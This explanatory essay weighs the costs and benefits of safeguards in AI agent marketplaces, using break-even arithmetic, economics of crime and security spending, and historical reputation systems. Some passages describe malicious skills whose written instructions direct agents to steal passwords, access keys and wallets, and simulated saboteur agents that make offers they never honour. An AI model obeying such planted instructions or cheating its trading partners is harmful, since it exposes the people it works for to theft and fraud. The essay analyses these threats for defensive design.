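# Is heavy governance of AI agent marketplaces worth its cost?

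## What is an AI agent marketplace, and what does governing one cost?

An AI agent marketplace is a platform or protocol on which AI agents find one another, agree terms, deliver work or goods, and pay. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a program built around a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. A person or an organisation supplies each agent's money and bears the losses. A safeguard is any rule or mechanism that a marketplace adds to reduce harm, such as an audit or a deposit. Governance overhead is the full cost of a safeguard, including the honest business it prevents.

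### One trade, and the ways to cheat in it

Suppose an agent working for a small software company needs someone to check some code for security holes. It posts the task with a description and a price, and other agents bid. The first agent hires one, receives the audit and pays, and then the two sides rate each other. Somebody can cheat at every step of this cycle. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *When Agent Markets Arrive*, built an experimental market called Diagon around much the same cycle.

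Agents in a marketplace can make offers they don't intend to keep. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) ran a simulated barter market of language-model agents and planted saboteurs in it. In the most damaging version, the saboteurs sent 766 attractive offers that they would never honour. Bidders can also lie about their ability, or mislead with a true record. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine one agent that has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and a newer agent that has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with 85% of the audits passed by expert reviewers. The first agent would rank higher on a single overall score, but a company that needs a security audit should hire the second.

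The poster chooses based on price, stated approach and reputation, so cheats target those criteria. In early 2026, attackers planted malicious packages on ClawHub, a market for agent add-ons. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that they gave the packages names similar to those of popular ones and inflated download counts and ratings to rise in the listings.

A seller who has won the job may deliver nothing, deliver work whose faults surface much later, or deliver an attack. The add-ons on ClawHub are called "skills". Each is a folder containing a file of written instructions, often with scripts, which an agent loads to learn how to do a task. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes two ways a skill can do harm. A script can exploit the agent's access to files, networks and commands, or the written instructions can direct the agent to do the damage. The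 packages in the ClawHub campaign targeted saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Buyers can cheat too. Code and analysis are hard to judge on receipt, so a buyer can call good work bad and pay less for it. Diagon's rules let the buyer pay as little as half the agreed price. Whichever side goes first takes the risk, since a seller can deliver the work and go unpaid, or a buyer can pay and receive nothing.

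Ratings come last and feed into the next trade. Natural reputation is what traders learn from their own dealings and from one another's reports, without a platform's score or enforcement. Engineered reputation is a score that a platform or protocol computes and publishes for each trader. Both depend on each name staying with the same party. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, for example to rate itself or to flood a market with listings. In whitewashing, a trader with a bad record returns under a new identity. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in a historical copy of ClawHub's catalogue and reports that bad actors republished the same skill under new author names.

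### The markets of late 2026

Some of these markets have no owner. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries, and its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes its three parts: an identity registry gives each agent a public entry, a reputation registry collects clients' feedback, and a validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. The reputation contract rejects ratings from an agent's own owner or operators, but an owner can still leave ratings from a second account. *AgentValve* cites measurements in which manipulating a score costs very little.

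A separate protocol, x402, handles payment. It revives an old web status code, 402 "Payment Required". When an agent requests a paid resource, it authorises a transfer in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar), and the transfer settles on a blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) describes x402 as the most widely deployed protocol of its kind as of July 2026. Industry counts ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of settlements, but how many reflected genuine demand from agents remained in doubt.

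Skill marketplaces work more like app stores. In November 2026 the main examples were ClawHub, SkillsMP and skills.sh, where authors publish packages and users search a catalogue and install what they choose. ClawHub also shows download counts, stars and a summary of its security scans.

Companies have opened their own marketplaces. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one on 30 June 2026 where agents hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The payments company Circle expanded its own on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace*. The sums can be tiny. Agents at an event in Abu Dhabi in late October used a marketplace called XDC AI to buy coffee and pay one another for services, for a day's total of just over $1,000, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents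 start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026).

These places differ in who can impose a safeguard. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company that runs a marketplace can expel a trader, but an open registry has no operator who can do that, so a safeguard has to be built into the protocol's code or the buyer's own software.

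### The safeguards

Engineered reputation is the least intrusive addition. In the version Ng and Shen tested, every agent starts with a score of 1. After each trade, the new score is nine tenths of the old score plus one tenth of the latest outcome, which is 1 for an honest trade and 0 for a defection. The score therefore falls and recovers slowly. One defection lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and ten in a row lower it to about 0.35.

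Identity checks tie an account to a real person or firm. This makes new identities harder to get, which hinders Sybil attacks and whitewashing. During the early 2026 campaign, publishing on ClawHub required an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

A transaction tax charges every trade. Economists recommend such taxes where trades produce an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside the trade. For example, if a company's agent installs a malicious skill that leaks customer data, the harm falls on the customers. A flat tax applies to honest and dishonest trades alike, so *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) also models a charge that rises with the risk. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *p* is the estimated probability that a trade is beneficial and *h* is the harm to outsiders when it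 is not. Each party pays a set fraction of the expected harm. If *p* is 0.8, *h* is 2 and the fraction is one half, each party pays 0.2.

In a random audit, the platform inspects a sample of trades and fines the violations it finds. The fine has to exceed the gain from cheating because some violations are never inspected. If the platform inspects one trade in ten and catches every violation in that sample, the fine must be more than ten times the gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub scans skills after publication instead of sampling them, using a check against known malware signatures and a code analyser that uses a language model.

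Suspension temporarily bars a trader from the market. One scheme in Ng and Shen's market starts with a warning, followed by three rising fines and then a suspension of three rounds, during which the agent can't produce or trade. The scheme applies when an agent defects in more than 40% of its trades over five rounds, or defects on the same partner three times in that window. An agent that keeps trading and varies which partners it defects on could therefore defect in two of every five trades without ever receiving a warning.

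Deposits and escrow put money at risk in advance. A seller forfeits a deposit for proven misconduct. A deposit that backs one specific claim, such as "this code contains no malware", is called a warrant. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the trade is complete or any dispute is settled. This protects the seller if the buyer vanishes, and the buyer if the seller never delivers.

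In mediation, a neutral party carries out the exchange. In Ng and Shen's simulation, if both sides delegate a trade, the software either swaps the goods or cancels, so neither side can defect. This works well for countable goods. A mediator of code audits could guarantee that a file and a payment change hands, but it would still have to find out whether the audit was any good.

Dispute procedures deal with harm after it has happened. Under Ng and Shen's rules, a victim pays 1 unit to complain, receives 3 if the complaint succeeds and is fined 2 if it fails. A win therefore nets 2 and a loss costs 3, so a victim that cares only about the money should complain only when its chance of winning exceeds 60%. Such fees deter frivolous complaints, but also some honest ones.

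### What the safeguards cost

Money is the most visible part of the overhead, and fixed charges take a larger share of small trades. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of Stripe, a card processor whose standard American online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents takes about 33 cents of a one-dollar sale. A flat fee for an audit or a complaint would also be large relative to the trade in a market where agents pay cents per request.

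Safeguards also use computation. In a simple trade, the second agent answers yes or no. Under the binding contracts that Ng and Shen tested, one agent proposes terms, the other reviews them and signs or refuses, and the software then enforces delivery and handles any breach. The extra stages require more language model calls, which cost money, and each stage gives an agent another chance to back out of the trade.

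Delay matters more for agents than for people because agents work so quickly. The median task in Diagon took 0.6 minutes to execute. If a human expert needed an hour to review it, the review would take a hundred times as long as the task.

Money held in escrow or as a deposit can't be used for anything else. *TrustedARI* (2026) describes a scheme for services whose price is known only after use. The buyer deposits the most it expects to spend, and the contract refunds the remainder once it receives proof of the actual bill. A buyer that deposits $10 and uses $2 worth of service can't use the other $8 until the refund arrives. This matters little for one session, but more for a firm with thousands of sessions open at once.

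Safeguards also block some honest trades. *Context Matters* (March 2026) reported that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Either malicious skills were very common or the scanners raised many false alarms. If a marketplace removed everything its scanner flagged, an honest author would lose a listing with every false alarm.

The last cost, and the hardest to measure, is the loss of honest traders who leave or never join. Because new agents have no track record, Chishti and colleagues suggest requiring larger deposits from them or limiting them to low-risk tasks at first, though they add that nobody has yet established the right balance. These terms may drive away capable newcomers with little money. In Ng and Shen's simulation, agents turned down or ignored about 30% of the contracts offered (1,448 of 4,817), reportedly because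 they saw the penalty clause as a risk to themselves. Some of those refusals may have come from agents that meant to cheat.

### Lemons, and the two sides of the dispute

The classic argument for bearing these costs comes from used cars. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyses a market in which sellers know whether a car is sound and buyers do not. To use invented numbers, suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, while a bad one (a "lemon") is worth $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. If half the cars are good, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $8,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so buyers realise that only lemons are left and offer no more than $5,000. No good cars sell, even though each sale would have made the buyer and seller $2,000 better off in total. This process, in which bad sellers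 drive out good ones, is called adverse selection.

The same thing can happen among agents, because a careful code audit takes more computation than a careless one. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the price can settle below what careful work costs. The damage then goes well beyond the cheated buyers. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes Akerlof, who counted "the loss incurred from driving legitimate business out of existence" as part of the cost of dishonesty.

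People who favour heavy governance argue that an agent market without safeguards will break down, and that agents make the problem worse because they can take new names at almost no cost. Their strongest evidence is the ClawHub campaign, in which investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February 2026. None of those accounts looked different in advance from an honest new publisher. Supporters can also argue that governance will become less expensive. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to lower the cost of verifying identity and enforcing contracts, though they also warn that cheap agents can congest a market with applications and offers.

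The opposing view is that most traders are honest most of the time and remember who cheated them, and that safeguards burden all of them because of the misconduct of a few. Simulations provide some support for this view. In Aiersilan and Savitt's market, a strict regime produced 40.2% less welfare (the total gain to participants, as the study measures it) than no governance, while the average estimated probability that an accepted trade was harmful stayed at 0.300. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because the strictly governed market also had a larger share of bad agents, and the agents followed fixed scripts and could not respond to penalties. Ng and Shen's results are mixed. Compared with communication alone, four of their seven mechanisms left honest traders worse off and three left them better off, with a single run of each.

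Whether a market with lemons fails depends on how many there are, so Akerlof's argument does not settle the matter for either side. In the example above, buyers will pay the $10,000 that sellers of good cars need as long as at least five cars in seven are good. Above that share, the market survives without any safeguard, and an inspection fee of more than $2,000 a car would wipe out the gain from trading a good one. If the share is lower, the good cars disappear from the market, and a $500 inspection would be well worth its cost.

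## How can one tell whether a safeguard pays for itself?

A safeguard pays for itself when the harm it prevents is greater than its governance overhead. Both amounts depend on the threat level, which is the share of attempted trades that are dishonest or harmful and the loss from each one. At the break-even threat level, the harm prevented equals the overhead. Below it, a market does better without the safeguard.

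### The break-even test

Consider a platform that is thinking of running an automatic check on every trade. It needs seven numbers:

- *q*, the share of attempted trades that are dishonest
- *r*, the share of those dishonest trades that reputation already stops
- *e*, the share of the remaining dishonest trades that the check stops
- *L*, the loss from each bad trade that goes through
- *c*, the cost of the check per trade
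- *f*, the share of honest trades that the check wrongly blocks
- *s*, the gain from an honest trade

Reputation lets through *q*(1 − *r*) of all attempted trades as undetected bad ones. The check stops a share *e* of these and saves *L* each time. Against this, the platform pays *c* for every trade, and it loses *s* on each honest trade that the check blocks by mistake. Honest trades make up 1 − *q* of the total, so the check pays when

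*q*(1 − *r*)*eL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*fs*

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *q* gives the break-even share of dishonest trades:

*q* = (*c* + *fs*) / ((1 − *r*)*eL* + *fs*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad trade loses $10 and an honest one gains $2. The check costs 20 cents per trade, stops 80% of the bad trades that reach it and wrongly blocks 3% of honest ones. Without reputation, the check breaks even when 0.26 / 8.06, or about 3.2%, of attempted trades are bad. If reputation already stops 70% of bad trades, the break-even share rises to 0.26 / 2.46, or about 10.6%.

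Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempted trades (5%) are dishonest. Without reputation, the check stops 40 of them and saves $400. The checks cost $200 and the blocked honest trades cost another $57, so the market gains $143 overall. With reputation, only 15 dishonest trades reach the check. It stops 12 and saves $120, but the costs are still $257, so the market loses $137 overall.

The result is sensitive to most of the inputs. Each row below changes one number from the case with no reputation.

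| Change | Break-even share of dishonest trades |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| Reputation stops 70% of bad trades | 10.6% |
| Reputation stops 90% of bad trades | 30.2% |
| The check wrongly blocks 20% of honest trades | 7.1% |
| The check costs 2 cents | 1.0% |
| A bad trade loses $100 | 0.3% |

False alarms can cost more than the check itself. A false-alarm rate of 3% costs about 6 cents a trade, but a rate of 20% costs about 40 cents, twice the price of the check. This matters for skill marketplaces, where one scanner flagged nearly half of a catalogue.

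The value of *e* is also easy to get wrong, because the platform has to measure it on the bad trades that reputation misses. Suppose reputation would stop 70 out of 100 bad trades, and the check on its own would stop 80. If the two work independently, the check stops 24 of the 30 that reputation misses. But both may catch the same crude cheats. In the worst case, all 20 trades that the check misses are among the 30 that reputation misses, so the check stops only 10 of those 30 and break-even rises from 10.6% to about 25%. A vendor who tested a scanner in a market without reputation would not see this overlap.

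### One-cent payments

Some agents pay each other a cent at a time. If the most a buyer can lose is that one cent, a 20-cent check on every trade can never pay for itself. Even if every trade were dishonest and the check caught them all, each check would save only one cent.

Checking only a random 1% of trades lowers the cost to 0.2 cents a trade, but by itself it also stops only a hundredth as many bad trades, so it still costs 20 times what it saves. Checking each seller once is more promising. If a seller goes on to make 1,000 sales, a single 20-cent check costs 0.02 cents a sale. This works only if the seller behaves the same way after the check as before it.

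The loss from a trade can also exceed its price. A buyer that pays one cent for malicious code could lose an access key worth thousands of dollars. If one trade in 1,000 is bad and a 20-cent check stops 80% of the bad ones, the check pays for itself only if the average loss from a bad trade exceeds $250, even with no false alarms. A platform therefore has to know what its traders are buying as well as what they pay.

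### Why some cheating should go unpunished

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied this kind of reasoning to law enforcement. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". To answer, he added up the costs of crime to society and looked for the level of enforcement that makes the total as small as possible. Writing *F* for the size of the punishment, his total is

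loss = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpFO*

*O* is the number of offences, *D* the net damage they do, and *C* the cost of catching and convicting offenders. *p* is the chance that an offence ends in a conviction, and *b* is the cost to society of each dollar's worth of punishment. *b* is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and above one for prison, because the prisoner loses income and freedom while taxpayers pay for the guards.

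More spending on enforcement raises *p* and reduces offences. Eventually, though, the next conviction costs more than the harm it prevents, and society does better to leave the remaining offenders alone. Fleury's (2019) encyclopedia entry on the essay, *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, summarises this result as an optimal amount of crime. Becker cites estimates that American police and courts spent an average of about $500 on each reported major felony in 1965.

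Becker's approach also explains why *L* is not zero when a seller takes $10 and delivers nothing, even though the seller gains what the buyer loses. Becker argues that thieves use up time and equipment. Where anyone can take up theft, people will keep doing so until the value of those resources roughly equals the amount stolen, so the $10 is a fair estimate of what society wastes. A simulation that adds up the gains of all its agents, including cheats, but leaves out the resources spent on cheating will understate the benefit of a safeguard.

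The essay also suggests a way to make enforcement cheaper. If offenders care only about their average gain, authorities can halve the chance of conviction and double the fine without changing the expected penalty, and they spend less on catching people. This could make enforcement worthwhile in the one-cent market. A platform could check one trade in 10,000, at a cost of 0.002 cents a trade. If cheating gains one cent each time and a check detects it 80% of the time, a fine of more than $125 makes cheating unprofitable on average.

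There are good reasons to doubt that this would work well. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the platform would sometimes fine an honest seller $125 over a one-cent job. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very severe, and a platform's reviewers might hesitate too. He also cites evidence from seven types of felony that a higher chance of conviction usually deters more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment.

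A more basic problem is collecting the fine. An agent that can return under a new name will abandon the old one rather than pay, so the platform has to take a deposit in advance. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system in which agents vote on rules, blockchain software enforces them and human owners answer for misconduct. They calculate that an agent would need to deposit about $376,000 to deter it from cheating on a high-risk task in a $100,000 project, which costs about $103 a day at 10% interest. The deposit figure depends on assumed detection rates, but Ruan and Zhang concede that only well-funded operators could afford to take part.

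### How much to spend

A safeguard that passes the break-even test is better than no safeguard, but it may still be larger than it should be. In a 2002 paper, *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb concluded that a firm should spend no more on computer security than about 37% of the loss it expects to suffer without protection.

The bound comes from diminishing returns. Suppose a firm expects to lose *V* in a year, and each extra dollar of security removes the same small fraction *k* of the remaining risk. After spending *z*, the firm expects to lose *V* × exp(−*kz*). It should keep spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar, which happens at *z* = ln(*kV*)/*k*. That amount is ln(*kV*)/(*kV*) of the original expected loss, a fraction that is never larger than 1/2.718, or 36.8%.

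Suppose *V* is $1,000. At the peak, the firm spends $368 and expects to lose another $368. If security is more effective than that, the firm should spend less. When the first dollar prevents $20 of losses, the firm spends about $150 and expects to lose another $50. When the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of losses, the firm should spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb proved the bound for two families of curves relating spending to risk, and the curve in this example belongs to one of them. They assumed that the firm cares only about average outcomes, that the size of the loss is fixed and that attackers don't respond to the defences. The bound can fail when protection is all or nothing. If a $600 system eliminates a $1,000 expected loss and no cheaper version does anything, the firm should buy it, even though it costs 60% of the expected loss.

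For a safeguard that a platform can scale up or down, the bound can still warn that the platform may be overspending. In the earlier example with no reputation, overhead at break-even is 80% of the expected loss. If returns diminish in the way Gordon and Loeb assumed, a smaller check would do better. Overhead falls below the bound, 37% of the expected loss, only when more than about 7% of trades are dishonest.

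### What a quiet market proves

The break-even test treats *q* as fixed, but the safeguard deters some would-be cheats. Suppose 6% of trades would be dishonest without the check and only 1% are dishonest with it. A platform that puts 1% into the formula will conclude that the check saves 8 cents a trade and costs 26, and will remove it. Losses then rise from 2 cents a trade to 60. The check was saving 58 cents a trade, mostly by deterring attempts that never appeared in the platform's records.

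A low rate of cheating doesn't show whether a safeguard works, because the safeguard may be deterring cheats or the market may have had few to begin with. Becker puts the direct cost of crime in the United States in 1965 at about $14.9 billion, and spending on enforcement and private precautions at about $6.1 billion. Neither figure includes the crimes that enforcement prevented, so comparing them can't show whether the $6.1 billion was well spent.

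A platform can learn more by changing the safeguard. For example, it could announce that it will stop checking trades in some randomly chosen categories, then compare losses there with losses elsewhere. This comparison can still mislead, because cheats may move from the checked categories to the unchecked ones. Becker makes a similar point about burglar alarms and other private protection. Offenders can choose among victims, so one victim's precautions reduce crimes against that victim much more than they reduce total crime. Similarly, a marketplace that drives its cheats to a competitor benefits its owners more than it benefits society.

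Traders also respond to the safeguard. Becker expected people to spend less on protecting themselves when public spending on enforcement rose. In an agent market, buyers who trust the platform's check may stop looking at a seller's history, which would weaken reputation and lower *r*. Suppose 10% of trades are dishonest and *r* falls from 70% to 50% as a result. The check then saves 20 cents a trade instead of 24, although buyers also save some effort.

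### Rare disasters and harm to outsiders

The formula uses an average loss, and a short record can give a very poor estimate of it. Suppose 1% of trades lose the usual $10 and one trade in 100,000 loses $50,000. The rare disasters cost an average of 50 cents a trade, five times as much as ordinary fraud. Yet a platform that examines 10,000 past trades has about a 90% chance of finding no disasters. If it finds none, it will estimate that the check saves 8 cents a trade, less than its overhead of 26 cents, and decide against it. But if the check also stops 80% of the disasters, it saves 48 cents a trade.

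This argument can also justify almost any safeguard. If the disaster happens once in a million trades, the check saves only 12 cents and isn't worth having. Ten thousand past trades are too few to tell the two cases apart, so the decision depends on a judgement about how such a disaster could happen. Anyone who defends heavy governance by citing rare disasters should have to explain how one would happen and why this particular safeguard would stop it.

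Average losses also don't show who bears them. A platform with a million trades can treat a $50,000 loss as an ordinary cost of business, but the same loss may bankrupt a small firm whose agent made the trade. Becker acknowledges this difference, noting that any one person is the victim of only a few offences, so that person's losses vary widely, and someone who dislikes risk would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid them.

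One response is to limit how much an agent can lose. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes assigning agents to tiers that cap the total penalties each can owe under its current contracts. Three tests measure how reliably an agent follows instructions, resists false information and changes its position when it should, and its weakest result determines its tier. Higher tiers require harder audits and more frequent random re-audits. This fits Becker's conclusion that more damaging offences justify both more detection and heavier punishment, and it avoids spending as much on a one-cent trade as on a $10,000 one. But the cap covers only penalties written into contracts. An agent that leaked a customer database could do far more damage than its cap reflects.

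The customers in that case are outsiders to the trade. Suppose a malicious skill costs its buyer $10 and the buyer's customers another $40. The check from the earlier example breaks even when 3.2% of trades are bad if only the buyer's losses count, and at about 0.65% if everyone's losses count. When the share of bad trades is between those two figures, a platform that considers only its own traders will reject a safeguard that society should want. Liability rules can make the platform or the seller bear the losses to outsiders.

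Whether a fee counts as a cost depends on the same choice of viewpoint. A trader rightly counts a transaction tax as a cost. For society as a whole, the tax moves money between parties, and the real costs are the expense of collecting it and the worthwhile trades it prevents. Two studies can therefore report different overheads for the same tax and both be correct.

### Break-even by market size

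Many safeguards have costs that don't depend on the number of trades. Suppose a scanner costs $9,000 a month to maintain and 2 cents each time it runs. At 50,000 trades a month, the total is 20 cents a trade, and break-even is 3.2%, as before. At 5,000 trades, the cost is $1.82 a trade and break-even rises to about 23%. At 500,000 trades, the cost is under 4 cents a trade and break-even falls to about 1.2%. A scanner that loses money for a new marketplace can therefore easily pay for itself in an established one. A large market may also attract more attackers, which would strengthen the case for the scanner.

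Ruan and Zhang propose measuring a market's break-even size, which they define as the smallest number of agents, *n*, at which the benefit of governance, *B*(*n*), exceeds its overhead, *G*(*n*). The benefit is the number of failures avoided multiplied by the average value of a project, and the overhead is the total fees for running the governance software on a blockchain. They expect the benefit to grow faster than the number of agents and the overhead to grow more slowly. They predict break-even at between 20 and 50 agents, and say that a figure above 80 would count against them.

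The paper contains no measurements of this ratio. It describes the experiments as still in progress, and its results tables are empty. The planned markets range from 50 to 1,000 agents, so Ruan and Zhang would have to extrapolate from a fitted curve to find a crossover below 50.

Their definition of overhead is also much narrower than a trader's. It leaves out money locked in deposits, human adjudicators' time, delays and any honest work that the system blocks. These omissions could change the answer a great deal. To use invented numbers, suppose overhead is 4 × *n*^0.8 and the benefit is *n*^1.2, where *n* is the number of agents. The two are equal at 32 agents, but if the full overhead is two and a half times as large, they are equal at about 316.

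The comparison also favours governance. At each market size, Ruan and Zhang plan to compare the full system with a market that has no rules or contracts. Their larger design includes a middle option, in which agents remember past dealings and agree on norms without enforcement, but the experiment on market size omits it. *B* would therefore include failures that memory and informal norms might have prevented without the full system. This is like setting *r* to zero in the break-even formula, which lowered break-even from 10.6% to 3.2% in the earlier example.

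The threat level in the experiment changes with the size of the market. About 15% of agents are adversarial at the start, and the plan adds 15 more adversarial agents partway through. That raises the adversarial share to about 35% in a market of 50, but only to about 16% in a market of 1,000. Because small markets would face a much greater threat, governance could appear worthwhile at a smaller size than it would if the threat were the same at every size.

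## When is reputation enough on its own?

The case for light governance depends on traders' memory and informal norms, which Ruan and Zhang's experiment on market size leaves out. A trader who cheats may lose future customers, so one who expects enough future business will stay honest without a platform's help. Relying on reputation also avoids deposits, audit delays, and scanners that reject honest sellers by mistake.

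### Why a trader stays honest

Suppose a seller earns $4 from each honest trade. It could earn $6 on one trade by delivering worthless work, but every buyer would then hear about it and never buy from the seller again. Whether the seller does better by cheating depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of a dollar the seller would earn on its next trade. It is below 1 because the money comes later and the next trade may never happen.

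An honest seller expects 4 + 4*δ* + 4*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − *δ*). A cheat gets $6 and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays when

4/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 6, or *δ* ≥ 1/3

A seller that cheats gains an extra $2 now but loses all its later trades, which are worth 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*). That loss equals the $2 gain when *δ* is one third.

This condition is easy to meet. For an agent that trades many times a day, the delay between trades hardly matters, so *δ* is roughly the chance of getting another trade. The seller in the example would stay honest even if that chance were only a little better than one in three. But the minimum *δ* rises with the gain from cheating. If an honest trade earns *h* and cheating earns *g*, *δ* must be at least 1 − *h*/*g*. A seller that earns $4 from an honest trade and could gain $400 by cheating needs a *δ* of at least 0.99, which means it must expect about 100 trades.

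The argument also fails if everyone knows which trade will be the last. The seller will cheat on that trade because it has no later business to lose. Buyers who foresee this will refuse the last trade, so the seller has no reason to be honest in the one before it, and so on back to the first trade. An operator who secretly plans to shut an agent down on Friday creates a milder version of the problem, because the agent has little reason to be honest on Thursday.

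### Why a good name has to earn a premium

Competition could eliminate the $4. If sellers undercut one another until the price only covers the cost of good work, an honest seller earns no profit, so it loses nothing when buyers shun it. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in 1981, and Carl Shapiro in 1983, developed the standard answer, which is that buyers have to pay more than good work costs so that a seller has profit to lose.

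If good work costs *G* and bad work costs *B*, the lowest price that keeps a seller honest is

*G* + (*G* − *B*)(1 − *δ*)/*δ*

Suppose a careful code audit costs $10 in computation and a careless one costs $4. With a *δ* of 0.9, buyers have to pay at least $10.67. At a lower price, a seller would earn more by doing one careless audit and disappearing. With a *δ* of 0.5, the minimum price is $16.

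So even natural reputation has a cost. Some of the premium is a transfer from buyers to sellers, but a buyer who would pay at most $10.50 goes without an audit that costs $10 to produce. Newcomers also can't charge the premium straight away, because if they could, cheats would keep entering the market to collect it. They have to build a reputation first, perhaps by selling good work at a loss. Like a deposit, this favours newcomers with money to spare.

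### Merchants without police

Two traders in a large market may never meet again, so a cheat has little to fear from the victim alone. Reputation deters cheating only if other traders hear about the cheating and act on it.

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that reputation was enough for the Maghribi traders, a group of eleventh-century merchants. They sold goods around the Mediterranean through overseas agents when courts could do little to enforce contracts. Greif concluded from their surviving letters and papers that they formed a coalition whose members relied on shared information about one another's conduct. Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a review of Greif's later book, describes one such letter. A trader in Sicily had asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of the trader's creditors, but the associate hadn't. The creditors wrote to merchants all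 along the coast, and the trader complained that "my reputation is being ruined".

Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that no document shows such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts as well as reputation. Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* that he had always acknowledged the traders' use of courts and that the other claims were wrong. Even Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders had a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements. The traders are therefore good evidence that reputation helped, but whether it was enough on its own is disputed.

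*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models reputation among traders mathematically. In the simplest version of the model, traders change partners every round, and each knows whether the current partner broke the rules in the previous round. The next honest partner cheats the offender in return, and an offender who accepts this returns to good standing.

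Forgiveness of this kind requires more patience than shunning for life. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the victim of a cheat loses $8. An offender can accept an $8 loss now and return to $4 trades, or it can protect itself now, earn nothing and face the same loss next time. Accepting the loss now is worthwhile only if −8 + 4*δ* is at least −8*δ*, so *δ* has to be at least two thirds, compared with one third under lifelong shunning.

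In the model, traders who never meet twice and know nothing about one another's past will cheat at every opportunity. Milgrom and colleagues therefore add a judge, based on the private judges who settled disputes among medieval merchants. Before a trade, each side pays the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. A trader who is cheated can then pay to complain, and the judge can award damages but can't force anyone to pay them. Traders pay the damages anyway, because nobody will trade honestly with someone who has an unpaid judgment. Only those who paid for the check may complain, which gives everyone a reason to check.

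The judge's fee is governance overhead. If each check costs $1, an honest trade in the earlier example earns $3 instead of $4, and *δ* has to be at least 0.4, if complaints and payments are cheap. When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody files a complaint or pays damages, but traders still pay for a check on every trade. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' worked cases, checks take a third of the profit from honest trade. In return, traders with a *δ* of 0.9 stay honest even though cheating once pays seven times as much as an honest trade.

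Milgrom and colleagues drew inspiration for the model from the fairs of Champagne, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this history too. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), they find that public institutions enforced contracts there. Their finding doesn't affect the mathematics, but it removes what would have been the best historical example of private judges enforcing contracts without the state.

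### What a good name was worth on eBay

The auction site eBay let people check a stranger's record with almost no effort. After an auction, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. Each listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran a controlled experiment to measure what that score was worth. One of them, John Swanson, was a vintage postcard dealer with a score above 2,000. He made up 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new names. He gave the same service under every name. He listed the lots in each pair two weeks apart, with the same details but different layouts, so that buyers wouldn't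 notice the experiment.

After discarding two pairs because of a pricing mistake, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or a little over a dollar on a typical $15 lot. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to about 19% more. Some of the premium may have come from customers who remembered Swanson. People who had left him feedback before the experiment made up 17% of the bidders on his lots, compared with 11% on the new sellers' lots.

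Even a premium that small could keep a seller honest if cheating destroyed his reputation. Suppose Swanson could save $8 by taking a buyer's money and sending nothing. If he lost his reputation, he would lose more than $8 in premiums within seven sales, and he listed dozens of lots a week. But one complaint wouldn't have ruined his reputation. He already had one negative rating, and a second would have barely changed a score above 2,000. The $4 and $6 example assumes that a seller who cheats loses everything, but an established eBay seller could probably have cheated several times before buyers noticed.

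In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers and left each of them one or two negative ratings. They then compared 35 pairs of lots from new sellers with and without complaints. The sellers with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but buyers seem to have missed a useful warning. In earlier eBay data, 0.71% of sales by lightly rated sellers with clean records led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers who already had such a rating.

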